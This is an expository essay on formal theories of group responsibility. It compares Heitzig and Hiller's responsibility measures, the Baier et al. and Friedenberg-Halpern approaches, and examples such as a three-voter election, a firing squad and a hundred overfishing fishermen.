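# Group responsibility: whether a collective can be blamed as one agent, and how group size affects blame

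## The question and the concepts needed to state it

Group responsibility is the responsibility that several agents bear together, either for something that has happened or for preventing something that might. Philosophers have long argued about whether a group itself can deserve blame, or only the people in it. Researchers in game theory, logic and computer science have produced a smaller, more technical literature on the subject. They represent a situation as a formal model and look for a rule that gives every agent, and every set of agents, a degree of responsibility for the bad outcome.

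A three-person election shows why groups need separate treatment. Three people choose by majority vote between a harmful option, U, and an acceptable one, A, and nobody may abstain. All three vote for U. Two votes would have been enough, so each voter can truthfully say that U would have won anyway. If that excuse is good, each of them has zero blame. But the three of them elected U with no outside help and no bad luck, so it would be odd to conclude that nobody is to blame. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, note that the vote is formally the same as a case from the philosophical literature in which three walkers lift a fallen tree off a jogger and two could have managed it, although the outcome there is good and the puzzle is about credit.

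The voters' excuse rests on an old principle: people are responsible for what they did only if they had an alternative. Harry Frankfurt gave it its standard wording in 1969, in a paper arguing against it. Much recent formal work turns the principle into a test, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what the others did. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) lists work from 2013 onwards that interprets the principle this way, and applies the test to three factories that each choose a lake to dump a pollutant in. Who is responsible under the test depends heavily on how the harm is described. Two of the factories could each have saved the fish in one particular lake by dumping elsewhere, but none of the three is responsible for the harmful outcome that the paper settles on.

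*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of a nuclear strike that needs both the President's authorisation and the officers' keys. Any one of these people can stop a strike, but when a retaliatory strike does not happen, there are situations in which nobody is responsible for that under the test. The paper calls this a responsibility gap, though "responsibility void" is the more common term. Looking at groups is one known way to close the gap, as *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes. It works in the election because no single voter could have guaranteed that A would win, but any two could.

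### Trees, strategies and scenarios

What anyone could have done depends on who could act, when, and what they knew. Heitzig and Hiller describe this with a decision tree with several agents, which game theorists call a game in extensive form. The tree branches from a single starting point. At a decision node, one agent picks from a finite list of actions, which includes doing nothing. At a probability node, the branch depends on chance, and everyone knows the odds. At an ambiguity node, the branch also depends on something outside the agents' control, but nobody can assign odds to it. Every path ends in an outcome node.

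*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) gives an example with both kinds of uncertainty. An autonomous vehicle encounters a deer and can either swerve or hold its course. Swerving works with a known probability p. If the vehicle holds its course, it crashes unless the deer moves, and the probability of that is unknown. Heitzig and Hiller, whose main interest is climate policy, think the difference matters morally. We have a probability when a certain carbon budget is estimated to give a 66% chance of staying within 1.5 degrees of warming. When several climate models disagree and there are no grounds for ranking them, we have only a set of possibilities.

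These trees mark some outcomes as ethically undesired, and the set of those outcomes is the undesired event. In the election, the undesired event is U's victory, whatever the voters wanted. Unlike games in the usual sense, the trees have no payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player likes each outcome.

A tree puts moves in sequence, but the three voters vote at roughly the same time and in secret. The tree can represent this with information sets, which are collections of decision nodes that the agent who is choosing cannot tell apart. Suppose voter 1 moves first in the tree. Voter 2 then has two decision nodes, one for each way voter 1 may have voted, and both lie in one information set because voter 2 does not know how voter 1 voted. Voter 3 has four nodes in one information set. There are eight outcomes, and U wins in four of them.

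A strategy is a plan that fixes an action for every decision that an agent or a group may still face. It must prescribe the same action at every point in an information set, because whoever is deciding cannot tell those points apart. Voter 3 therefore has two strategies, U and A. If she could see the earlier votes, she would have sixteen, because she could choose either action after each of the four possible histories.

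A scenario covers everything else. It specifies what all agents outside the group will do and how every ambiguity turns out and, if the group does not know where in the tree it stands, it specifies that too. Put a strategy and a scenario together and only chance is left, so one can calculate the likelihood of the undesired event. For the vehicle that swerves it is 1 − p in either scenario. For the vehicle that holds its course it is 0 if the deer moves and 1 if the deer stays. In the election chance plays no part, and every likelihood is 0 or 1. Seen from voter 1, there are four scenarios, one for each pair of votes by the other two:

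| Voter 1 votes | Both others vote U | The others split (two scenarios) | Both others vote A |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The excuse is simply that voter 1's choice matters only in the middle column, and the actual election falls in the left-hand one. Whether this excuse succeeds depends on which columns should count, and the five measures that Heitzig and Hiller compare differ mainly on that question.

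As a group grows, it controls more and has less to be unsure about. A pair of voters has four strategies and faces two scenarios, while all three voters together have eight strategies and face only one.

The table gives no probabilities for the columns, although voters usually have some idea how others will vote. Heitzig and Hiller leave such beliefs out on purpose and treat other people's free choices like any other ambiguity. One reason, which Hiller and colleagues spell out, is that such probabilities are close to impossible to assess objectively. The other reason is moral, since reasoning from what others will probably do gives people excuses that Heitzig and Hiller do not want to allow. As a result, an opinion poll before the election changes nobody's responsibility, even if it predicts a landslide for U. This is open to dispute. Someone who voted carelessly on excellent evidence that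 the outcome was settled seems less blameworthy than someone who did the same in a race they knew to be close, and the rule ignores that difference.

### Looking back and looking ahead

"Responsible" has two easily confused senses. Backward responsibility is responsibility for what has been done. It is close to blame, and one assesses it once the outcome is known. Forward responsibility is responsibility to avoid an undesired event. It is close to duty, and one assesses it before a choice. In the climate case, as Heitzig and Hiller put it, one can ask who is to blame for the changes that are already inevitable and who has to act now. Formally, a group has backward responsibility at an outcome node of the tree and forward responsibility at a decision node.

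Forward and backward responsibility can fall on different people. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) describes a car accident with three victims who all need help at once. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can help one victim. The undesired event is that at least one victim dies. Before anyone arrives, any three bystanders could jointly guarantee that everybody lives, but no two could, so forward responsibility lies with each group of three. Suppose bystanders 1 and 3 help while 2 and 4 walk on, so one victim dies. The paper assigns backward responsibility to bystander 4 alone, because she came last and knew that the remaining victim depended on her. Bystander 2 could still hope that the others would help.

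That verdict uses what they call strategic backward responsibility, which requires that the group could have prevented the event given what it knew at the time. They also define a causal kind, which depends only on whether different behaviour would have changed the outcome, regardless of what the group knew. Its central idea is a joint change of moves.

### Changing moves together

In the election above, if one voter switches from U to A while the other two still vote U, then U wins by two to one, whichever voter switches. If voters 1 and 2 both switch while voter 3 still votes U, A wins by two to one. A group deviation is a change of moves that all members of a group make jointly while everyone else's moves stay fixed. Any two voters in this election can improve the outcome by deviating together, but no voter can do so alone.

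Game theorists have studied such changes since the 1950s. In the best-known idea of stability in games, the Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves is stable if no player can gain by changing alone. Robert Aumann extended this to groups in *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games* (1959, reprinted 2009). He introduced the strong equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no group can deviate so that every one of its members gains. *Stability Scores* (2011) defines a group's new joint move as a strict deviation if, while all outsiders keep their moves, it gives each member a higher payoff, not just an equal one, than the moves everyone actually makes.

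Often no combination of moves is stable in this sense. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) gives the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so either would abandon mutual silence. But both do better if both keep silent than if both confess, so together they would abandon mutual confession. Later authors therefore consider fewer deviations. Some allow only deviations by groups up to a certain size. Others, as *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) explains, consider players who can talk to each other but cannot make binding promises, so their agreements must hold without enforcement.

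Theories of responsibility also use the idea of a joint change, but the change must be one that would have prevented the undesired event, whether or not it would have benefited the members. On the definition by Baier and colleagues, a group is causally responsible if its members could have avoided the event by following a different joint strategy, with the others' strategies and the outcomes of chance held fixed. The group must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it passes the same test. Among the three voters, each pair is causally responsible, but no individual is, and neither is the trio, because any two of its members could have avoided the event.

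Their voting example has eleven voters, and A loses by four votes to seven. Any two of the seven could have reversed the result by switching together, so the causally responsible groups are exactly the pairs of voters from the majority. Before the vote, a group needs six members to guarantee that A wins whatever the others do. The two numbers differ only because the first is calculated with the others' actual votes held fixed.

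One of Heitzig and Hiller's conditions lets an observer treat a group like a single agent. They relate this condition to the branch of game theory that deals with group strategies and group deviations, though they do not define their measures by deviations in the way described above.

The two voters may never have met, and may have had no way to switch together. Heitzig and Hiller count any non-empty set of agents as a group and say that they deliberately do not require a shared identity or any means of communication or coordination. Hiller and colleagues let whoever builds the model decide which agents form the group. This is convenient, but it may also be the weakest point in borrowing Aumann's idea of joint changes. Aumann's players might really agree on a joint change, because all of them gain from it. For strangers who had no way to reach each other, it takes a further argument to get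 from what would have happened if they had changed together to blame.

### Putting numbers on groups

A responsibility function, R, assigns each non-empty group G a number R(G) for its responsibility for the undesired event in a given situation. Typically 0 means no responsibility and 1 means full responsibility, though the total can exceed 1 when a group has missed more than one chance to prevent the event. R assigns seven such numbers when there are three voters and 2,047 when there are eleven, because that is how many non-empty groups they form.

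Some terms describe how the numbers for different groups hang together. R is monotone if adding members never lowers the number, so that R(G) ≤ R(H) whenever H contains all of G. The other terms compare two groups that have no member in common with the group they form when taken together, G ∪ H:

- R is subadditive if R(G ∪ H) ≤ R(G) + R(H).
- R is superadditive if R(G ∪ H) ≥ R(G) + R(H).
- R is additive if the two sides are always equal.

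With only two agents, i and j, there is one comparison to make:

| R of i alone | R of j alone | R of both together | Which terms apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | additive, monotone |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | subadditive, monotone |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | superadditive, monotone |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | subadditive, not monotone |

A superadditive function with no negative values is also monotone, because a group's value is at least the sum of its parts' values and so at least the value of either part. A nonnegative measure that can assign a larger group less blame than a smaller group within it is therefore not superadditive.

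(Heitzig and Hiller state the superadditive condition for all pairs of groups, overlapping ones included. That cannot be what they want. Combine a group with itself and the condition becomes R(G) ≥ 2R(G), which no positive number satisfies.)

Most public debate treats responsibility as additive. If a country's responsibility for climate change is its share of past emissions, then the responsibility of two countries is the sum of their shares. Heitzig and Hiller object with a case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment. On some views, including the legal theory of complicity, each of them is more than half as responsible as a lone killer would be. Then either the pair is more than 100% responsible, or the pair's responsibility is not the sum of its members' responsibility.

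The election example shows the opposite. A group gets the number 1 if some or all of its members could have reversed the result by switching together, and 0 otherwise. Two single voters have 0 each and 1 as a pair, so for the three voters this function is superadditive and not subadditive. With eleven voters and a result of four to seven, the same function is neither superadditive nor subadditive. Two single members of the majority have 0 each and 1 together, but two separate pairs from the majority have 1 each, and the four voters together still have only 1. It can therefore be a mistake to ask whether a measure in general makes the whole more or less than its parts, because the answer may depend on which parts one picks.

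### Three questions, a second example and four views

The theories disagree about three questions. The first is whether how a group is made up affects its blame. If one member had made another member's moves as well as their own, and everything else had gone the same way, would the group be exactly as much to blame? The second is whether a larger group can be less to blame than a smaller group inside it. The third is whether a group's blame is more than, less than or equal to the sum of its members' blame.

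The election is a good test for some of this, but in it voting for A can never do harm. In a second example, from Hiller and colleagues, neither available move is safe. Two drivers (autonomous vehicles in the original) approach each other on a two-lane street and will collide unless they get out of each other's way. Each can move to their own left or their own right. They pass safely if both go left or both go right, and crash in the other two outcomes. In the tree, one driver chooses first and the other chooses without seeing that choice, so the second driver's two decision nodes form one information set.

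Four views of what a group's blame is give different answers to the three questions. On the first, an observer can assess a group as though a single agent had made all of its members' moves. On the second, there is one amount of blame for an outcome, to be divided among the people involved. Baier and colleagues divide it with a formula called the Shapley value, and the more recent *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does the same. On the third, each contributor answers in full for their own part, however many others contributed. On the fourth, only organised groups with some way of reaching decisions as a body can bear blame as one agent, which excludes three strangers who happen to vote alike.

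## The view that a group can be assessed as one agent

On this view, an observer may pick out any set of people, including strangers, and ask how much blame a single agent would deserve for making all of their moves. Heitzig and Hiller develop the view in the most detail, and many of their choices come from a dislike of what they call dodging. Agents dodge when they offer a calculation that assigns them no blame, without denying that they took part in something bad.

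Suppose the N soldiers in a firing squad have orders to shoot an innocent prisoner, and any one bullet would kill. One soldier reasons that each of the others will fire with probability p, so her own shot matters only if they all hold fire, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^(N − 1). With ten soldiers and p at one half, this is about 0.002. Heitzig and Hiller (2019) point out in *Measures of individual and groupwise ex-post and ex-ante responsibility* that blame measured this way shrinks exponentially as the squad grows. They reply that the soldier cannot rightfully claim to know p, because the others choose freely. She knows only that they may or may not fire, and if none of them does, her shot decides whether the prisoner lives. On their view, she is therefore fully responsible if she shoots and not at all responsible if she doesn't, however many others there are. They accept this probability-based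 measure only where p really is known. Hiller and Heitzig (2021) add in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* that beliefs about the other soldiers may affect how responsible she feels, but should not affect an ideal observer's judgement.

Refusing to use probabilities for other people's choices removes only one excuse. Each of the three voters in the election can still say that the other two votes were enough. If any non-empty set of agents counts as a group, whether or not its members can talk to each other, there is still a larger set to assess when every individual has an excuse. If only organised groups could bear blame, there might be no group to blame here, because three strangers are not an organisation. Heitzig and Hiller do not make exactly this argument, but they think it is no serious problem that no individual is responsible for an outcome, as long as some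 group is. In their view, earlier theories assign responsibility cautiously and accept voids, while theirs assigns it generously and sometimes assigns too much, and the right rule is probably somewhere in between.

One may still object that it is unfair to assess people together if they could not act together. Heitzig and Hiller can answer part of this objection. If two people could have phoned each other before choosing, the tree includes the call as an action, and on several of the paper's measures, someone who doesn't call is more to blame for what follows. This accounts for communication when the observer assesses an individual, but not when the observer assesses a group. An observer who treats two strangers as a single agent with a single joint choice assumes they could coordinate, whether or not they had a phone.

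### The two conditions

Two conditions make it possible to treat a group as one agent, and all five of Heitzig and Hiller's measures meet both.

- Independence of group composition: if i and j are both in G and every move that j makes in the tree is handed to i, then R(G) stays the same.
- Independence of others' agency: if an agent outside G makes a choice at some node, and that node becomes an ambiguity node with the same branches, then R(G) stays the same.

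The principle of independence of others' agency generalizes the lesson of the firing squad. It treats outsiders' choices like any other ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities. In ordinary game theory, by contrast, a player's best move usually depends on how likely the player thinks the others' moves are.

Heitzig and Hiller link independence of group composition to the study of group deviations, and the link is fairly close. Comparing two of a group's strategies in one scenario means comparing what happens before and after a group deviation. But Aumann held the outsiders' actual moves fixed, while most of the measures below consider everything the outsiders might do.

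The election shows how the two conditions reduce a tree with many agents to a tree with one. Suppose we want to assess voters 1 and 2. Independence of group composition lets us reassign voter 2's ballot to voter 1. Independence of others' agency lets us replace voter 3 with an ambiguity node that has one branch for U and one for A. The tree now has one agent, who casts two ballots without knowing how the third will turn out. Heitzig and Hiller list further conditions under which the tree can be simplified to have at most one ambiguity node, placed at the start. For elections, they also merge all of a group's ballots into one choice, which goes further than assigning the ballots to one agent.

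The same two conditions rule out dividing blame by head count. If three voters share the blame for U equally, voters 1 and 2 have two thirds of it between them. If voter 2's ballot is then given to voter 1, only two voters remain, and each gets half the blame. The share for those two ballots has fallen from two thirds to a half, although nobody has voted differently. If we then treat voter 3 as an ambiguity, voter 1 is the only agent left and has all the blame.

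Voting-power indices fail for the same reason. The Banzhaf index counts how often a voter would decide the result, across all the ways the others might vote, and then scales these counts to add up to 1. Three voters with one ballot each get a third each. But if one voter has two of the three ballots and casts them together, that voter always decides and the other never does, so the index for those two ballots rises from two thirds to 1. Heitzig and Hiller also have a condition that adding an exact copy of an existing possibility to the tree changes nothing, which excludes rules that merely count possibilities.

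### Five measures

In most earlier formal theories, agents are responsible only for what their acts helped to cause. Hiller and colleagues argue that making a bad outcome more likely is a separate ground for responsibility. For example, the law punishes failed attempts at a crime even though the harm never happened. Four of the five measures therefore compare likelihoods, but they differ in which ones they compare.

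Let v be a node where a member of the group chooses an action a, and let v+a be the node that action leads to. Let ℓ(v, σ, ζ) be the likelihood of the undesired event if the group follows strategy σ from v onwards and scenario ζ holds. Each of these four measures assigns a number to every decision the group made leading to the outcome, and the group's backward responsibility is the sum of these numbers.

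The strict-causation measure serves as a benchmark:

R0 = 1 if the event was not yet certain at some v but became certain at v+a, and R0 = 0 otherwise.

At most one decision on any path can have this effect, so a group is responsible exactly when it contains the agent who made that decision. The measure cannot deal with chance. Someone who chooses a 99% likelihood of disaster over a 1% likelihood is assigned 0 responsibility, because disaster was never certain.

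The guaranteed-likelihood measure repairs this. It starts from the likelihood that would remain even if the group did everything right from now on and everything else went as well as it could:

γ(v) = the minimum of ℓ(v, σ, ζ) over all strategies σ and all scenarios ζ

R1 = the sum of γ(v+a) − γ(v) over the group's decisions

An agent who picks the 99% likelihood over the 1% now gets 0.98. But the measure is too optimistic about what is unknown. In Hiller and Heitzig's example, an agent pulls the trigger of a gun without knowing whether somebody else has loaded it. If nobody has, the guaranteed likelihood of a death is 0 before and after the shot, and the agent gets 0. The 2020 version of the measure also counts only scenarios that start from the group's actual position in the tree, even if the group cannot know that position.

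The worst-case measure considers every position that the group thinks possible, and assumes that everything outside the group's control goes as badly as it can:

μ(v) = the minimum over σ of the maximum over ζ of ℓ(v, σ, ζ)

R2 = the sum of μ(v+a) − μ(v) over the group's decisions

(If the group cannot tell several nodes apart, the largest difference among them counts.) The careless shooter now gets 1, because before the shot the agent could ensure, by not shooting, that nobody died, and afterwards the worst case is a death. But no action can raise the worst-case likelihood once it is already 1. In another of Hiller and Heitzig's examples, an agent throws a rock at a window without knowing whether somebody else's rock has already broken it. Because it may have, the worst-case likelihood of a broken window was already 1, and the agent gets 0 even if the window was intact.

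So one measure lets agents assume the best and the other lets them assume the worst, and each assumption yields an excuse. The risk measure avoids both by going through the scenarios one at a time. In each scenario, it compares the best that the group could do before the action with the best it could still do afterwards. The difference is the shortfall, and the largest shortfall is the risk:

ω(v, ζ) = the minimum of ℓ(v, σ, ζ) over all strategies σ

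ρ(v, a) = the maximum over ζ of ω(v+a, ζ) − ω(v, ζ)

R3 = the sum of ρ(v, a) over the group's decisions

The shooter gets 1 because the shot would have killed if the gun had been loaded. The rock thrower also gets 1 because the rock would have broken the window if it had been intact. *A Mathematical Theory of Responsibility in Complex Multi-Agent Decision Problems with Uncertainties*, a project summary from the Berlin mathematics centre MATH+, applies the measure to a robber who stabs someone whom a doctor then treats. The victim has a 50% chance of dying if the doctor is negligent and a 1% chance with regular treatment. The doctor treats the victim properly and the victim lives, but the robber still gets 0.5, the larger of the two shortfalls, because the robber was not entitled to count on a good doctor.

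In some situations, though, every available action carries a risk. The negligence measure subtracts the part that the group could not have avoided:

R4 = the sum, over the group's decisions, of ρ(v, a) minus the smallest risk that any action at v would have carried

The example of a vehicle meeting a deer illustrates all five measures. Suppose swerving has an 80% chance of avoiding a crash, but the chance that the deer moves is unknown.

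| Measure | Vehicle swerves | Vehicle holds course |
|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed likelihood | 0.2 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.8 |
| Risk | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Negligence | 0 | 0.6 |

The guaranteed-likelihood measure favours holding course, because the deer might move and then there is no crash. The worst-case measure favours swerving. The risk measure is above zero for both actions, since swerving would add a 20% chance of a crash if the deer was about to move, and holding course would add 80 percentage points if it was not. The smaller risk was unavoidable, so the negligence measure subtracts 0.2 from both, which leaves 0 for swerving and 0.6 for holding course. If swerving worked only 30% of the time, the negligence measure would give 0.4 for swerving and 0 for holding course.

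By design, none of these numbers depends on what the deer then does. In their 2019 talk, Heitzig and Hiller distinguish factual responsibility, for a bad outcome that happened, from counterfactual responsibility, for one that might have happened. In their view, the actual outcome determines which kind applies but not the degree. Many people will find this hard to accept, since we normally blame a driver who kills someone more than an equally careless driver who doesn't. But Heitzig and Hiller are not trying to describe how people actually judge, and they regard the difference between the two drivers as luck.

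The sums can exceed 1. In one example from the talk, an agent unexpectedly gets a second and a third chance, wastes all of them and ends up at 2.8. Hiller and colleagues therefore prefer to combine the numbers for single decisions by taking 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − r), where r is the number for one decision. Two decisions at 0.9 each then give 0.99 instead of 1.8.

For three of the measures (guaranteed likelihood, worst case and negligence), forward responsibility at a node is the largest value the measure assigns to any available action. For the risk measure, it is the group's influence, which is the largest gap within any single scenario between the highest and lowest likelihoods the group could bring about.

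### Voids or unavoidable blame

Under the negligence measure, each of the two drivers approaching each other has a risk of 1 whatever they do, even if they pass safely, because either move could be the one that makes them crash. Heitzig and Hiller call such assessments "tragic". Their talk gives the further example of a penalty kick, in which the kicker and the goalkeeper are both fully responsible whichever corner they choose.

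The negligence measure assigns each driver zero blame, even if they crash, because neither action carried less risk than the other.

Hiller and colleagues proved that if a formula for single decisions treats situations alike when an agent cannot tell them apart, it must either leave some agents unable to avoid blame, as the risk measure does, or allow voids, as the negligence measure does. Suppose that a choice gets 0 if it makes a good outcome certain when every alternative would have made a bad one certain, and 1 in the opposite case. For the driver who chooses second, going left must get 0 if the first car has gone left, because it makes a safe pass certain, and 1 if the first car has gone right, because it makes a crash certain. But the second driver cannot know which way the first car has gone, so equal treatment requires the same number in both situations. At least one of these requirements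 must therefore be dropped. Hiller and colleagues would rather keep equal treatment, since responsibility should not depend on things outside the agents' knowledge.

If an observer treats the two drivers as one agent making a joint choice, that agent could have sent both cars left. So when they crash, the pair's negligence is 1, although each driver's is 0. Whether this answer is satisfying depends on whether it makes sense to blame a pair of strangers for a mistake that neither of them made.

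### Which measure meets which condition

Heitzig and Hiller compare the measures on eleven conditions. Four of these concern only forward responsibility or its relation to backward responsibility, so they do not apply to strict causation, for which Heitzig and Hiller define no forward version in the 2020 paper.

| Condition | Strict causation | Guaranteed likelihood | Worst case | Risk | Negligence |
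|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive decisions by one fully informed agent can count as one decision | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| It does not matter whether an unknown comes before or after a choice | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Group size monotonicity | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Ruling out a possibility never raises forward responsibility | n/a | no | no | yes | no |
| No voids: without chance or ambiguity, some group is responsible for every bad outcome | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
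| No unavoidable blame: every group has a strategy that keeps it free of blame | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Forward responsibility never exceeds the blame a group could still incur | n/a | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Full forward responsibility if acting would help, though the agent fears it might not | n/a | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Full forward responsibility if acting would not help, but the agent cannot know this | n/a | no | no | yes | yes |
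| Luck, harm done: full blame if the act was needed for the harm, though for all the agent knew the harm was coming anyway | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Luck, no harm done: full blame if the act could have done harm but happened not to | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

No measure meets every condition. Only risk and negligence meet both conditions on luck, which is the main reason to prefer them to the other three measures. Hiller and Heitzig also rank these two highest. The two differ on voids and unavoidable blame, as in the example of the drivers.

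The row on voids requires only that some group be responsible, and only in trees without chance or ambiguity. Yet the counterexample that Heitzig and Hiller give for the worst-case and negligence measures contains an ambiguity node, which this condition excludes, and elsewhere in the same paper they write that both measures always leave some group responsible. That claim is correct if a group's moves count as one joint choice. In a tree where nothing is left to chance and a harmless outcome was possible, the group of all agents could have picked that outcome and did not, so both measures give it 1. The "no" in the table is therefore more worrying for individuals than for groups, at least if one is willing to treat a group's moves as one choice.

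The same paper also addresses the worry that its worst-case measure seems to reward staying ignorant. On its simplified account, humanity around 1970 did not know whether the danger was global warming or an ice age. If humanity had no way to find out, the measure assigns it a degree of 0 for heating the planet, because either course might have ended in disaster. But if the tree also includes the option to find out first, learning reduces the worst-case likelihood of disaster to 0, and passing up the chance counts as a failure of degree 1. Ignorance therefore does not excuse an agent who chose it, as long as the tree includes the option to learn.

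### Three votes for the harmful option

All three voters vote for U. To assess a group, Heitzig and Hiller treat its members' ballots as a single choice made at the start, and all other ballots as an ambiguity that comes afterwards.

A single voter who votes for U scores 0 on the first three measures. Strict causation gives 0 because the result is still open after her vote. The guaranteed likelihood of U stays at 0 because both of the others might vote A, and the worst-case likelihood stays at 1 because both might vote U. But if the others split, U wins if she votes U and loses if she votes A. Her shortfall in that scenario is 1, and so is her risk. Had she voted A, her risk would have been 0 in every scenario, so nothing is subtracted from her risk and her negligence is also 1.

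Two voters have four ways to vote and face two scenarios. The likelihood of U's victory is then as follows:

| The pair votes | Third voter votes U | Third voter votes A |
|---|---|---|
| U and U | 1 | 1 |
| U and A, in either order | 1 | 0 |
| A and A | 0 | 0 |

The pair makes U's victory certain by voting U twice, so strict causation gives 1. Their votes raise the guaranteed likelihood by 1, from 0 (the lowest in the whole table) to 1 (the lowest in the top row). The worst-case likelihood also rises by 1, because two votes for A would have kept U out whatever the third voter did. The shortfall is 1 in both columns, and two votes for A would have carried no risk, so risk and negligence are also 1. All three voters together face only one scenario, and they elected U when they could have elected A, so every measure gives them 1.

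| Measure | Any one voter | Any two voters | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guaranteed likelihood | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negligence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each voter's excuse succeeds on the strict-causation, guaranteed-likelihood and worst-case measures when we assess her alone, but it fails when we assess any two voters together. On the risk and negligence measures, the excuse fails even for a single voter, because she took the risk that her vote would be the deciding one.

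For strict causation and guaranteed likelihood, the zeros depend on how one draws the tree. If we leave the tree as it was, with voters 1, 2 and 3 moving in turn and unable to see each other's votes, voter 2's ballot makes U's victory certain. In the 2020 version, both measures therefore give her 1 and the other two 0, although she differs from them only in being drawn second. This fault is the reason for the two entries of "no" in the table's row on unknowns before or after a choice. Heitzig and Hiller can write in one place that these measures always leave some individual responsible, and in another that they give no single voter any responsibility, because the two statements are about different trees.

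The measures divide in much the same way before anyone votes. Under the guaranteed-likelihood and worst-case measures, only a majority has forward responsibility to keep U out, while each voter has full forward responsibility under the risk and negligence measures.

These results hold for an electorate of any size when the ballot has only two options. An individual who votes for U scores 1 on the risk and negligence measures whether there are three voters or three million, and whether U wins narrowly, wins by a landslide or loses. Heitzig and Hiller point out that this departs from the common idea that a group's blame should grow with the number of its members who voted for U. The score is defensible as a judgement on how someone voted, but it is not much use for working out who should pay for the damage, because everyone who voted for U has the same score.

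However, the results depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose one ballot is drawn at random and the option on it wins. Each of the three voters then adds a third to the probability that U wins, and on every measure except strict causation, one voter scores 1/3, two voters score 2/3 and all three score 1. These fractions come from the probabilities in the lottery, although they match a division by head count.

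A third option causes more serious trouble. Suppose there are at least five voters, who may abstain, and at least two acceptable options besides U. Someone who wants to keep U out cannot know which acceptable option has the best chance of beating it, so a vote for any of them might be wasted. The risk measure therefore gives each individual voter 1, including those who voted against U, which Heitzig and Hiller call a major problem. The negligence measure gives each individual voter 0, including those who voted for U, because any other vote might also have helped U to win. Both results are hard to believe, but they disappear under approval voting, where people may vote for as many options as they like. A vote for everything except U then carries no risk, and a voter who approves only of U again gets 1 on both measures.

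## The view that blame is one amount to be shared out

If everyone who voted for U has full blame, as on the risk and negligence measures, the scores don't help decide how much each of them should pay for the damage. In another family of theories, there is one amount of blame for an outcome, and each person involved gets part of it. The observer first works out how much each possible group is to blame, then uses those numbers to divide the blame of the group containing everyone involved among its members.

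*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the fullest statement of this method. It extends an earlier definition of blameworthiness for a person acting alone.

### One person's blame, discounted by cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make blame depend on how much difference a person could have made and on what it would have cost. Suppose someone did a and could have done b. Let δ be the amount by which b would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome, or 0 if it would not have lowered it. Then:

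blame for doing a rather than b = δ × (N − extra cost of b) / N

Cost includes effort, time, emotional strain and danger. The extra cost is 0 if b was no more costly than a. A person's degree of blame is the largest value that any alternative gives. Whoever applies the definition has to choose N, which must be greater than the cost of every available act. The larger N is, the less a high cost reduces blame.

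In one example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. δ is 1, the highest possible value, but if N is only just above the cost of dying, Bob's blame is close to 0.

The probabilities describe somebody's beliefs, though not always those of the person being judged. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is safe to drive, and a doctor who never read the warnings may think a drug is harmless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. They also let people assign probabilities to what others will do, which Heitzig and Hiller do not allow for the soldier in the firing squad.

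### A hundred fishermen

A hundred fishermen live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, the whole stock will die. Each thinks it very likely that ten others will overfish, so he overfishes too, and by the end of the year the fish are gone.

The stock was almost certain to die whatever any one fisherman did, so each fisherman's δ is close to 0 and each is almost blameless. The answer to the drunk driver case doesn't work here, since each fisherman predicted exactly what happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed the problem in their own version of the story and found it "somewhat disconcerting" that each might get much less than an equal share. They suggested treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blame would be close to 1, but left open how to divide that blame among them.

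Friedenberg and Halpern add a condition. The fishermen are to blame as a group only to the extent that they could have coordinated at a reasonable cost. They might have lobbied politicians to cap catches, installed sensors to monitor each boat, or gone on a boat trip together to build some sense of shared responsibility. It would be very hard to model all of this in detail, so Friedenberg and Halpern attach a cost directly to each state of affairs that a group could have brought about. They describe such a state by probabilities, for example each fisherman's probability of overfishing once the sensors are in place. The cost includes the effort of coordinating and the expected costs of what the members then do. If there are several ways to reach the same state, the cheapest one counts, and states that the group had no way to reach drop out. The formula keeps its shape:

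blame of a group = δ × (N − extra cost to the group) / N

Now δ compares the actual situation with the coordinated alternative, and again the alternative that gives the largest value counts. Suppose sensors would have cut the chance of collapse from 1 to 0.1 at an extra cost of 200, and N is 1,000. The fishermen's blame is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If no two of them speak the same language and coordinating would have cost 950, their blame is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. It makes no difference whether the fishermen would have accepted the cost, because they could have lobbied even though the cost may have seemed far too high to them.

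This partly answers the complaint that it is unfair to assess strangers together, because two strangers without a telephone are now less to blame as a pair. But it also brings back responsibility voids. If coordinating was hard enough, nobody is much to blame for the dead lake, not even all hundred fishermen together. The model also has everyone act only once, so it can't directly represent fishermen who made coordination difficult by walking out of a meeting the year before. Friedenberg and Halpern leave such sequences of acts to later work.

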